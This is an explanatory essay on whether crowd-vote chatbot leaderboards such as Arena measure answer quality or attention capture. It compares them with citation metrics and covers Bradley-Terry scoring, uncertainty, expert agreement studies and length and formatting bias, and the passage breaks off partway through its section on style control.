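# Do crowd preference leaderboards for chatbots measure quality or attention capture? Lessons from citation metrics

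## How votes become a chatbot ranking and citations become a score

A preference leaderboard ranks chatbots by people's choices between pairs of answers. The largest one, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. Anyone can open its website, type a question, read two answers without knowing which chatbots wrote them, and vote for the better one. Arena uses millions of these votes to calculate a score for every model (the trained program behind a chatbot) and publishes the scores as a ranking. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, observe that consumers, investors and AI companies treat such rankings as a credible sign of a model's quality.

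A voter on a chatbot leaderboard may prefer an answer because it is right or because it has nicer headings, and the vote counts the same either way. Researchers have worried about a similar problem with citations for decades. Universities, funders and journals judge scientific work partly by how many times later papers cite it, and careers come to depend on these totals, but people cite papers for their own reasons, as voters do. The dispute over citations is much older than the one over leaderboards, so there is a long record of what goes wrong with such totals and which fixes helped.

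### One battle, from prompt to vote

A single comparison on Arena, called a battle, starts with an empty text box. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site deliberately suggests no prompts, so that questions will be varied and close to real use. Two anonymous models then answer side by side, and the user can vote at once or keep talking to both until one seems better. Arena's *How It Works* asks voters only to decide which answer "best fits your needs". They get no marking scheme because Chiang and colleagues thought it would be too hard to get a large crowd to apply one consistently. Picking the better of two answers is also easier than giving each a mark.

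Arena reveals the models' names after the vote. According to its *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, and comparisons in which the user picks the two models by name do not count. Chiang and colleagues also describe a keyword filter that removes conversations mentioning a model or its maker, so a vote probably won't count if the user gets a chatbot to say who built it. After each vote, two new models answer the next prompt, even within the same chat, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Very little of this has changed since LMSYS, the academic group that started the site, announced its launch in *Chatbot Arena* (2023).

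Voters who cannot choose between two answers have been able to click "tie" or "both are bad" instead. Older ranking code, quoted by a user in *Human level representation?*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, treats both buttons alike and credits each model with half a win. Two useless answers can therefore count the same as two excellent ones. Because a battle compares the models only with each other and not with an outside standard, a disappointed user cannot mark both of them down. Arena has a stricter rule for one newer source of votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it turns about a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles and has counted the resulting votes since May 2026. It discards any of these battles in which the user skips the choice.

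### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would mislead, since a model that meets weak opponents wins more often. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single strength, ξ, and derives from two strengths the chance that one competitor beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

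Two chatbots of equal strength each have a one-half chance of winning. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Arena launched with Elo ratings, the chess system that adjusts a player's rating after every game. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry, which fits all the votes together, because it gives better statistical estimates. A fixed version of a chatbot, unlike a chess player, should not improve or decline, so the order of its battles carries no useful information.

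The formula lets Arena compare models that have rarely been paired. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their battles, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C at the same rate. The odds multiply, so A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if no voter has ever seen the two together. This relies on the strong assumption that one number per model is enough for every prompt and every voter. If A is better at programming and C is better at poetry, their order depends on how many people ask for poems.

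Arena makes two adjustments when it calculates the scores. The first corrects for Arena showing some models more than others, especially new and leading ones. Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says that the company reweights votes to cancel this effect. In the version that Chiang and colleagues describe, a vote on a pair that appears twice as often counts half as much. The second adjustment, style control, estimates how much length and formatting sway votes and removes that effect from the scores.

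Last comes the scale. Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, a step it calls "purely cosmetic", so that the scores look like chess ratings. On the chess scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, which puts powers of ten into the formula, with R for the rescaled score:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Hays and colleagues report that in March 2026 the first model on Arena had a 58% win rate against the twentieth. The odds are 0.58/0.42, or 1.38. The base-10 logarithm of 1.38 is 0.14, and 400 times that is 56 points. (Natural logarithms would give 129 points for the same odds, so the base matters when converting scores back into win rates.) Even with a 56-point gap and nineteen places between them, the twentieth model still wins 42 of every hundred battles against the first.

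Gaps at the very top are smaller still. On November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 points, seven more than the second model, and the fifteenth had 1,493 (Arena, 2026). Arena also ranks models by subject, and on software and IT questions the leader was one point ahead, 1,549 to 1,548 (Arena, 2026).

| Gap in points | Chance that the higher model wins | Where the gap occurs |
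|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | First and second on software and IT questions, November 2026 |
| 7 | 51.0% | First and second for text, November 2026 |
| 34 | 54.9% | First and fifteenth for text, November 2026 |
| 56 | 58.0% | First and twentieth, March 2026 |
| 222 | 78.2% | Gemini 4 Carbon and Granite 4.1 8B, a small and very cheap model, November 2026 |
| 400 | 90.9% | Ten-to-one odds, by definition of the scale |

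### How much a place in the ranking means

A score is an estimate from a sample of votes, and another sample would give a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that produces a range containing the true value 95 times in 100. The ranking code the company released under its earlier name, LMArena, computes such an interval for every model.

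If 100 people had compared the first and twentieth models directly, the confidence interval around the 58% would run from about 48% to 68%, so those votes alone could not rule out that the twentieth model was better. Hays and colleagues say a pair of models on Arena usually gets tens to hundreds of votes, but distinguishing a true 51% preference from an even split takes nearly 10,000.

Bradley-Terry does better than this because it also uses all of both models' battles against other opponents. Even so, the margins of error are wide compared with the gaps between models. In the simplest case, where a model faces opponents of similar strength whose scores are already known, 1,000 votes give a margin of about 22 points either way. Arena requires at least that many votes before it lists a model, and it usually waits for more. With 10,000 votes the margin shrinks to about 7 points, and the margin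 on the difference between two such models is about 10. On the November text leaderboard, 14 points separated the models in fifth and fifteenth place.

For this reason Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. If three models score 1,520, 1,512 and 1,500 points, each with a margin of 7, the middle one's interval overlaps with both of the others, so its spread runs from first to third. The column of plain ranks leaves out this uncertainty and ranks every model without ties, and a company that wants to advertise a first place will quote that column.

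More votes narrow the intervals, and Arena has many. Its November 22 text leaderboard covered 427 models and used 9,241,799 votes. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes across the whole platform, including images, video and code. In January 2024, Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three votes each.

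A confidence interval, however, covers only the random error from which votes happened to come in, not biases that voters share. If most people favour the longer answer whatever it says, ten times as many votes will measure that bias more precisely without removing it.

There are other sites like Arena. Design Arena, which compares AI-made designs, had about 5.3 million users in August 2026, according to the investor-research firm Sacra. LLM Stats also runs blind comparisons, but it publishes its best estimate of a model's skill minus three standard deviations, rather than the estimate itself, so a new model with a lucky streak stays low until more votes arrive. Arena sorts by the best estimate, so a lucky new model can briefly appear near the top.

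### Three ways to score citations

Citation metrics are far simpler to calculate. The best known is the impact factor, which scores journals. A journal's 2025 impact factor is the number of citations it received that year to anything it published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of citable items (roughly, research articles and reviews) it published in those two years. A journal with 300 such citations and 100 citable items has an impact factor of 3.0. Because this is an average, it can hide large differences between papers. If one paper drew 200 of the 300 citations, the other 99 averaged about one each. Hiring committees have nevertheless used the impact factor to judge individual papers and the people who wrote them.

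The h-index, proposed by the physicist Jorge Hirsch in 2005, scores an author by the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each. An author whose five papers have 25, 12, 6, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4, because four papers have at least four citations but not all five have at least five. If the top paper went from 25 citations to 2,500, the index would stay at 4. Three more citations, one for the fourth paper and two for the fifth, would raise it to 5.

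Neither number accounts for biologists citing far more than mathematicians do, or for old papers having had longer to collect citations. Field normalisation corrects for both by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type. A mathematics paper with 12 citations in a group that averages 4 scores 3.0, while a cell biology paper with 30 citations in a group that averages 40 scores only 0.75. Bradley-Terry makes a related correction for chatbots by adjusting for the strength of their opponents.

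Unlike citations, Arena votes are cast blind, and this difference matters a great deal. A scientist who cites a paper knows who wrote it and which journal published it, and usually has some idea how famous it already is, while an Arena voter knows none of this about the two models. But the scientist should have read the paper and used it, whereas the voter has typically just skimmed two answers. In the data that Chiang and colleagues describe, the average conversation lasted 1.3 exchanges and the average answer was 269 tokens (word fragments), or about 200 English words.

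### What the numbers are supposed to measure

Psychologists met this problem early, since nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the quality people take it to measure. To assess it, researchers check whether the measure agrees with other good measures of the same quality and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. An Arena score with high construct validity as a measure of answer quality would rise when experts find fewer mistakes in a model's answers, but not when the model merely uses more bullet points.

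Whether votes measure quality depends on which quality one has in mind. Chiang and colleagues wanted to measure how well models match human preferences. The text leaderboard's heading refers to the model that is "the best at everyday chat", and the investors whom Hays and colleagues mention presumably care about something broader. Votes measure what people prefer on the spot almost by definition, so the remaining worries there are who votes and whether anyone cheats. But if the aim is to find the model that gives the most correct and useful answers, votes are only evidence, and someone has to show how good that evidence is. Much of the disagreement over Arena comes from people switching between these two aims.

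A measure can also lose its validity over time. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Most people now know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose a chatbot developer can gain ten points either by working for a year to reduce factual errors or by working for a week to make the chatbot's tone warmer. While nobody is trying to raise the score, it may follow accuracy quite well. Once a high rank brings in customers, every developer works on tone first, and scores rise while accuracy stays the same, even if voters judge answers just as they did before.

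A vote might reflect an answer's tone and formatting more than its accuracy. Suppose a user asks for a two-day plan for an unfamiliar city and gets two answers. The first is plain and gets the opening hours right. The user votes for the second, which is cheerful and has a heading for each half-day but sends them to a museum on a day it's closed.

If votes track correctness and usefulness, this one was a mistake, and the model with more correct and useful answers will still come out ahead over thousands of battles. Or the user may really prefer the second answer, because a plan with headings is easier to follow on a phone. This person would choose it again after hearing about the museum and go on another day. The vote could also be a case of attention capture, which means winning a judgement through features that catch the eye or please the reader without making the answer more correct or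 useful. In that case, the user chose the answer for its bright layout and friendly opening, never thought to check the hours, and would take the vote back on learning about them.

A second vote would help distinguish votes based on quality, taste and attention capture. After voting once, each person would get a reliable check of every claim in both answers and time to try them out, then vote again. If the first vote tracked correctness and usefulness, it would already favour the answer that holds up. If it reflected a taste for headings, the voter would still prefer the answer with headings after seeing the check. If it came from attention capture, it would change. Some people would defend their first choice out of stubbornness, so the test is imperfect, but it can help separate causes that a simpler and cheaper experiment cannot. If a researcher removes an answer's headings, leaves the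 words alone and finds that it wins less often, the headings mattered, but the change in win rate doesn't show whether they dazzled people or helped them find things.

Arena found that the answer on the left had an advantage in the battles it makes out of ordinary chats. This is clearly a bias, since an answer's position on the screen doesn't affect its quality, and Arena now corrects for it when it fits the scores.

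The same three possibilities exist for citations. A scientist may cite a paper because its result is sound and the new work builds on it, because its approach is appealing, or because everybody else cites it. As with votes, each citation counts the same whatever the reason.

"Attention" has another meaning, familiar from social media, where companies measure how long people stay and how often they come back. An Arena vote records neither, so a chatbot that people open every day out of habit or loneliness gains nothing on the leaderboard from those visits. A model's score, high or low, is therefore not evidence of whether it holds people's attention in that sense. The vote also doesn't record what the user did with the answer afterwards, which would be better evidence of usefulness. Arena partly addressed this in June 2026 with a separate leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry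 out tasks in many steps. That leaderboard's scores draw on what users do, such as downloading the files a model has made or asking it to try again.

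## Checking votes and citations against expert judgement

The best argument for relying on votes and citations is that people who check the work carefully tend to agree with them. Researchers have tested this by asking experts to rejudge Arena battles and by comparing citation counts with the marks British panels gave to academic publications. Agreement is modest for a single vote or paper but can be much better for averages.

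### Experts judge the same battles again

Chiang and colleagues ran an early check of this kind in their 2024 paper, using models that are now long out of date. They randomly picked 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, had faced the much weaker Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley acted as the experts. They judged the answers blind, checked facts with outside sources such as a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

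Arena voters agreed with an expert in 73% to 83% of battles, depending on the expert and the pair of models. The two experts agreed with each other in 90% of the Llama battles and 79% of the GPT-3.5 battles. Chiang and colleagues think the experts disagreed mostly because some prompts have no single right answer. They estimate that the crowd disagreed with the experts 5 to 10 percentage points more often than the experts disagreed with each other, and they attribute this gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. But their estimate averages a gap of over 14 points in the Llama battles and a gap of about one point in the GPT-3.5 battles, where one expert agreed with the crowd more often than with the other expert.

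Lopsided contests also inflated the agreement rates. GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 81.2% against Llama-2-13B among Arena voters and 89.4% with the first expert. Two people who picked winners at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, leaving ties aside). The crowd and the first expert agreed 73% of the time. In the other three pairings of crowd and expert, agreement was roughly 5 to 12 points higher than random picks at their win rates would produce, so voters and experts did share some judgement about individual answers, but less than "83% agreement" suggests.

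The win rates are more reassuring, because the crowd and the experts preferred the same model overall in both contests. The experts preferred it by a wider margin. The crowd's 81.2% win rate against Llama equals a lead of 254 points on Arena's scale, while the two experts' win rates would give leads of 370 and 329. Careless voting would produce this pattern, since random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the gap between two models but leaves the better one ahead.

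Newer checks are more favourable to voters. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a site like Arena for code, where people can run the programs that the two models write. Two programmers with more than five years' experience rejudged 470 of its sessions, with up to ten minutes for each. They agreed with the original votes 80% and 86% of the time, and with each other 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.61 and 0.72 between the voters and each programmer, and 0.67 between the two programmers. An ordinary vote on this site was therefore about as good a guide to one expert's opinion as another expert's vote. Running the programs probably helps, because a fault that is hard to see in the code may be obvious on the screen.

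In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), models competed to animate a few dots to look like a living thing in motion. The experts' judgements were more consistent than the public's, although there were no facts to look up. They were experts in language models rather than human movement, so they may have just looked more carefully.

| What people judged | Crowd with experts | Experts with each other |
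|---|---|---|
| Chat answers, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B (Chiang and colleagues) | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| Chat answers, GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo (Chiang and colleagues) | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |
| Computer code (*BigCodeArena*) | 80.4% and 86.0% | 83.2% |
| Animations (*Can Large Models Fool the Eye?*) | 84.3% to 88.7% | 94.9% and 96.2% |

### Citations against peer review

Britain has, almost by accident, run a large test of citations against expert judgement. Every few years, panels of academics read work from the country's universities and give each piece up to four stars, with four meaning "world-leading". Universities submitted 190,962 publications to the 2014 round of this exercise, the Research Excellence Framework (REF). By 2017–18, a four-star publication earned an English university about £10,000 a year. The exercise cost an estimated £246 million, so people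 asked whether a computer could count citations instead.

*The Metric Tide* (Wilsdon and colleagues, 2015) compared expert panels' marks for individual papers with the papers' field-normalised citations. The correlations were only about 0.2 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Wilsdon and colleagues concluded that metrics should support expert judgement, not replace it.

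Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK*, argued that citations and peer review should be compared by institution rather than by paper, because the REF grades institutions. For each university and field, they compared the share of publications given four stars with the share among the 10% most cited for their field and year. The correlation was 0.86 in physics and above 0.8 in economics, chemistry, clinical medicine and public health, but only 0.39 in mathematics.

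Averages agree better because many of the errors cancel out. An excellent paper in a tiny specialty may get few citations, and a mediocre paper with a handy method may get hundreds, but a large department will have some of each. A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose that a paper's citations and its panel mark each equal its quality plus an independent error, and that the errors have 2.33 times the variance of quality. For single papers the correlation is then

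1 / (1 + 2.33) = 0.30

Now suppose that a tenth of the variance in quality lies between institutions, the rest being differences among papers from the same place. Averaging over 100 papers divides the error and the within-institution part by 100, which gives

(0.1 + 0.9/100) / (0.1 + 0.9/100 + 2.33/100) = 0.82

So a correlation of 0.3 for papers and one of 0.8 for institutions can both be right. Citations can be nearly useless for judging a single scientist's latest paper but work quite well for judging a whole physics department.

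The model assumes that the two errors are independent, but in the REF they may not be. Some panels had citation data, and reviewers on other panels could have looked it up. If reviewers score a paper higher because it is famous, citations and peer review will agree more closely without either measuring quality any better. Traag and Waltman raise this possibility, and averaging over more papers doesn't remove an error that both measures share.

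Correlations can also make a metric look better than it is because universities differ in size. Multiplying each university's share of top papers by its number of publications raises the correlation in mathematics from 0.39 to 0.96, mainly because big universities have more papers of every kind. Traag and Waltman therefore also calculated how the number of four-star publications, the main basis for funding, would change if citations replaced the panels. In physics, the typical institution's total would change by 12%. They estimate that a second panel might well have changed it about as much, but they had to simulate that panel because nobody has ever run one. In biology, the typical change was 32%, despite a correlation of 0.98 between the totals. Changes at individual universities could be larger. Oxford would lose 22% of its four-star physics papers, and Aberystwyth would gain 255%.

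The result also depends on which papers are counted. Traag and Waltman discuss an analysis by the publisher Elsevier that found a correlation of only about 0.3 in physics and clinical medicine. They think this is most likely because Elsevier counted everything the universities had published, while Traag and Waltman counted only the work the universities had submitted.

### Does averaging rescue votes as well?

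Crowd votes match expert judgement up to a point. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used 10,461 comparisons between the answers of six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other on half the items. To avoid breaking ties, Jha looked at the 2,885 items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Even there, the crowd and the experts picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time, and this is probably an underestimate, because items with unanimous verdicts tend to be easy. Yet the two groups ranked the six models in the same order.

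*Ideation Arena* (2026) gives a more extreme case. Experts compared research ideas written by language models and agreed on which was better overall only 56.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But thousands of noisy votes can still produce a stable ranking. When the researchers repeatedly removed half the experts and recalculated the ranking, its correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.98.

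However, Jha's perfect match was partly luck. Replacing crowdworkers with experts typically moved a model's win rate up or down by about two percentage points, and collecting more votes would not remove this shift. Two models less than about 4.3 points apart therefore have at least a 5% chance of swapping places when the judges change. One gap between neighbouring models in the ranking was 11.1 points, but the other four were under 3, and the closest pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping. Jha estimates that the chance of at least one model changing rank is 28% with six models, 86% with ten and almost 100% with twenty, assuming that the models are evenly spread over the same range.

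For evenly matched models, a difference of 4.3 percentage points in win rate equals about 30 points on Arena's scale. In November 2026, only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth. If expert voters would shift Arena's scores as much as they shifted Jha's, they would have a fair chance of reversing the order of nearly any pair in the top fifteen. They would still be very unlikely to rank a small, cheap model above a leader 200 points ahead of it.

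Citations can distinguish a strong physics department from a weak one, but they shouldn't settle which of two similar departments is better. Companies at the top of Arena compete over similarly small gaps, which averaging votes can't reliably measure.

### Unchanged models and harsher voters

If votes measure something real about a pair of models, the verdicts should stay the same as long as the models do. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* with 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between two fixed models, meaning dated versions that the developer promises not to alter and open models whose files anyone can download. They then measured how the verdicts on each of the remaining 2,231 pairs changed over time.

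Voters became much harder to please. "Both are bad" votes made up 17.1% of the total over the whole period, and their share for the same pair of chatbots rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Chen and colleagues checked whether people had started asking harder questions, but the rise was nearly as large after they adjusted for language, subject and difficulty. Even for easy English prompts, the share rose by 1.30 points a month. It also rose between changes to the website's design, although the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 2.61 points a month depending on how finely they divided the period.

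The change seems to come from the voters. Among people who voted over at least a month (identified by network address, so a few may be whole offices), an individual's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote, which suggests that they had got used to better chatbots elsewhere. Meanwhile, the models on the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Voters' standards kept pace, and the "both are bad" share across all battles went from 19.4% to 20.6%.

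Voters' preferences between two models barely moved in 2024. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. The data are consistent with a total change of up to about 1.9 points either way over those seven and a half months, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share did fall in 2023, by as much as 9.4 points, but there were few votes then and they covered a small set of early models. The 2024 result is good news for a leaderboard that depends on choosing between answers, because people who find both answers disappointing can still tell which is better.

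The scores may not be as steady as the choices, though. Chen and colleagues counted a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, as Arena's older ranking code did. Suppose the stronger of two models always wins two-thirds of the votes that name a winner. If 70% of all votes name one, its overall win rate is 61.7% and its score is 83 points higher than the other model's. If only 56% do, its win rate is 59.3% and its lead is 66 points. The order is the same, but the lead is a fifth smaller even though neither model has changed.

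Chen and colleagues found evidence that Arena votes are reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives the same result. An unreliable measure can't be valid, so this removes one serious worry about votes, at least for a period that ended in August 2024. But validity requires more than reliability. The study used Arena votes from the whole period to decide which model was "stronger", so the flat line shows that voters in August 2024 agreed with voters in January. It doesn't show that either group was right or that the winning answers were correct, because a bias that both groups shared would leave the line just as flat.

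### Expert questions and a test of facts

Ranking models on difficult questions alone can show whether their order changes. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* describes the Expert leaderboard that Arena launched in November 2025. A language model classifies each prompt, without seeing the answers, by whether it looks like a question from someone at the forefront of a field. About 5.5% of prompts pass, and Arena ranks the models using only the votes on those prompts.

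The name is a little misleading. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, published a month later, refers to prompts from "expert users", but the system assesses only the wording of the question, and nobody checks whether the voter can tell a right answer from a wrong one. One of the published examples asks how Kakutani's fixed-point theorem helps to prove that Nash equilibria exist, which either a professor or a student preparing for an exam might ask.

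The expert and general rankings differ. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the version that reasons before answering, came first on the initial Expert leaderboard but fifth on a general list that LMArena published alongside it, which gave eight occupational fields equal weight. A ChatGPT version of GPT-4o came seventh on the general list and missed the Expert top thirty. Some of this movement is noise, because the Expert leaderboard has a twentieth of the votes and therefore much wider margins of error, 26 points either way for its leader. Other differences are far too large to be noise. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were practically tied on general prompts, with 1,460 and 1,465 points. On expert prompts they had 1,545 and 1,440, which means that Claude would win 65% of their battles.

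It is harder to say whether the Expert order is closer to the truth. People who ask advanced questions may judge answers better, or may just like a different style. LMArena compared the order with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that uses expert judgements of professional work. Five models appear on both lists, and the two lists order only one of the ten pairs differently. GDPval has GPT-5 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the Expert leaderboard has Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead. This count assumes that OpenAI tested the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1, but LMArena didn't know which version was tested. With the other version, three pairs differ. The result is encouraging for Arena, but five models that differ a lot in age and ability are easy to rank.

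A test with known answers avoids the problem of taste. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) puts this rate at 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for its sister model Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) puts the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released later.

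Gemini 4 Carbon also led Arena's text leaderboard on November 22, so the voters' favourite is a model that seldom bluffs. But Argon and Opus 5.5 had both joined that leaderboard in September, as Arena's changelog records, and voters placed both of them below Carbon. They therefore agreed with the factual test about Carbon and Opus and disagreed with it about Carbon and Argon. (The Opus comparison is rough, because Artificial Analysis tested that model at a higher effort setting than the one Arena had added.)

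Even a perfect match would prove less than it seems to, because the guessing rate leaves out how much a model knows. For example, a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on half of the other 20 would give 10 wrong answers. A more cautious model that knows only 40 of the answers and guesses on a fifth of the other 60 would give 12. The second model has a much lower guessing rate, but a user would get more correct answers and fewer wrong ones from the first, and could reasonably vote for it.

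## Longer and more formatted answers win more votes

Attention capture is easiest to look for in length and formatting, because a computer can count an answer's words and headings without understanding them. Arena's style control adapts an earlier correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI model votes on the answers.

### Length bias in an AI judge

AlpacaEval, developed at Stanford University, gives a fixed set of 805 instructions to a chatbot and to a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. For each pair of answers, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the chatbot's answer is better. The chatbot's win rate is the average of these probabilities. Because no human takes part, developers can test a new model quickly and cheaply.

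In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's win rate changes when it is asked for longer or shorter answers. They told models either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as they could while still giving all the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers are the baseline, so they score 50% by definition. Its detailed answers scored 64.3% and its concise ones 22.9%. Some of the concise answers may have left out something useful, but that can hardly explain a 41-point difference between answers from the same model. Asking for detail also helped weaker models. It raised Claude 2.1 from 15.7%, almost level with a 2023 version of GPT-4 at 15.8%, to 24.4%.

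To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would be if a model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They use logistic regression, which adds up several influences and converts the sum into a probability. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, the formula is

P(m wins) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The θ terms are the overall quality of the two models. Δ is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh curve flattens out, so the first few hundred extra words have more effect than the next few hundred. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each instruction and take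 the average.

Controlling for length removes most of the swing in GPT-4 Turbo's score, which is 51.6% when the model is asked for detail and 41.9% when it is asked to be concise. The correction does less for Claude 2.1, which still gains five points when asked for detail. Some of that detail may have been useful, or the correction may miss part of the bias.

Correcting for length changed the leaderboard a lot. One small open model, made by Mistral and trained further by Snorkel, wrote answers more than twice as long as those of the 2023 GPT-4. It led GPT-4 by 34.9% to 15.8% before the correction and trailed it slightly, 30.0% to 30.2%, afterwards. Dubois and colleagues note that this is consistent with developers of open models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers. Length still affects scores on newer benchmarks with AI judges. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length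 Shapes Magnitude* (2026), one model's score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard-v2 fell from 20.4 to 17.3 after length control.

A correction like this can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted excellent results at equal length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large length effects reduced it to 12.2%, still about three times the uncorrected rate. The trick works because AlpacaEval fits a separate length effect for each model. Arena fits one length effect for all models, which a single developer would find much harder to distort.

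### Human voters and length

People may not share an AI judge's biases. Dubois and colleagues mention that people showed a similar preference for length in earlier data, but they think developers could exploit the judge in ways that probably wouldn't work on people.

AlpacaEval's judge was probably more biased toward long answers than Arena's voters were. Adjusting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Arena didn't yet adjust for length in early 2024, so its ranking still reflected any preference its voters had for long answers. If the voters had liked length as much as the judge did, removing the judge's bias should have lowered the correlation. With so few models, though, the increase might be chance (p = 0.07).

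Voters tend to choose longer answers. On Showdown, a rival leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, users of the company's chat application compare two answers in the middle of a conversation. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (Scale AI, 2025), an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other one and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot, and visitors compared the chatbots' answers blind. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that named a winner.

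These raw figures mix length with quality, because a better model may also write more. They also depend on the task. In the role-play comparisons of *SocialArena* (2026), the longer answer won just 51% of the time. The answers were short, and the judges worked from detailed criteria and had to justify each choice. Voters on Arena and on Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, don't work from detailed criteria or have to justify their votes. The paper *compar:IA* (2026) warns that some of the French site's users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully.

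### How style control works

Arena's correction first appeared in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post published that August. LMSYS wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience with them suggested. It kept the Bradley-Terry formula but replaced the difference in strength, ξ_A − ξ_B, with a sum S that has four extra terms:

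S = ξ_A − ξ_B + γ_length · z_length + γ_lists · z_lists + γ_headers · z_headers + γ_bold · z_bold

Each z compares the two answers on one feature. For length, LMSYS starts with (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). A 20-token difference gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescales the values so that one unit is one standard deviation. The γ coefficients show how much each feature affects the vote, and LMSYS estimates them together with the models' strengths.

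The regression can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because answer lengths vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles overall but 70% of those in which its answer is unusually long compared with its opponent's. The regression attributes the extra wins to length. It then assumes that length helps just as much when one model is always wordier than another, and subtracts that advantage from the wordier model's score.

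In the 2024 data, the coefficient for length was 0.249. This means that if two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other has odds of e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1, and wins 56% of the time. That advantage equals 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. The coefficients for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019) correspond to about five, four and three points.

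Formatting looks so weak partly because it overlaps with length. Long answers tend to have more lists, so the two effects are hard to separate in this data. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, and those for bold text and headers rose to 0.056 and 0.044.

The adjustment moved several well-known models, as LMSYS's results show. (Models could share a rank.)

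| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
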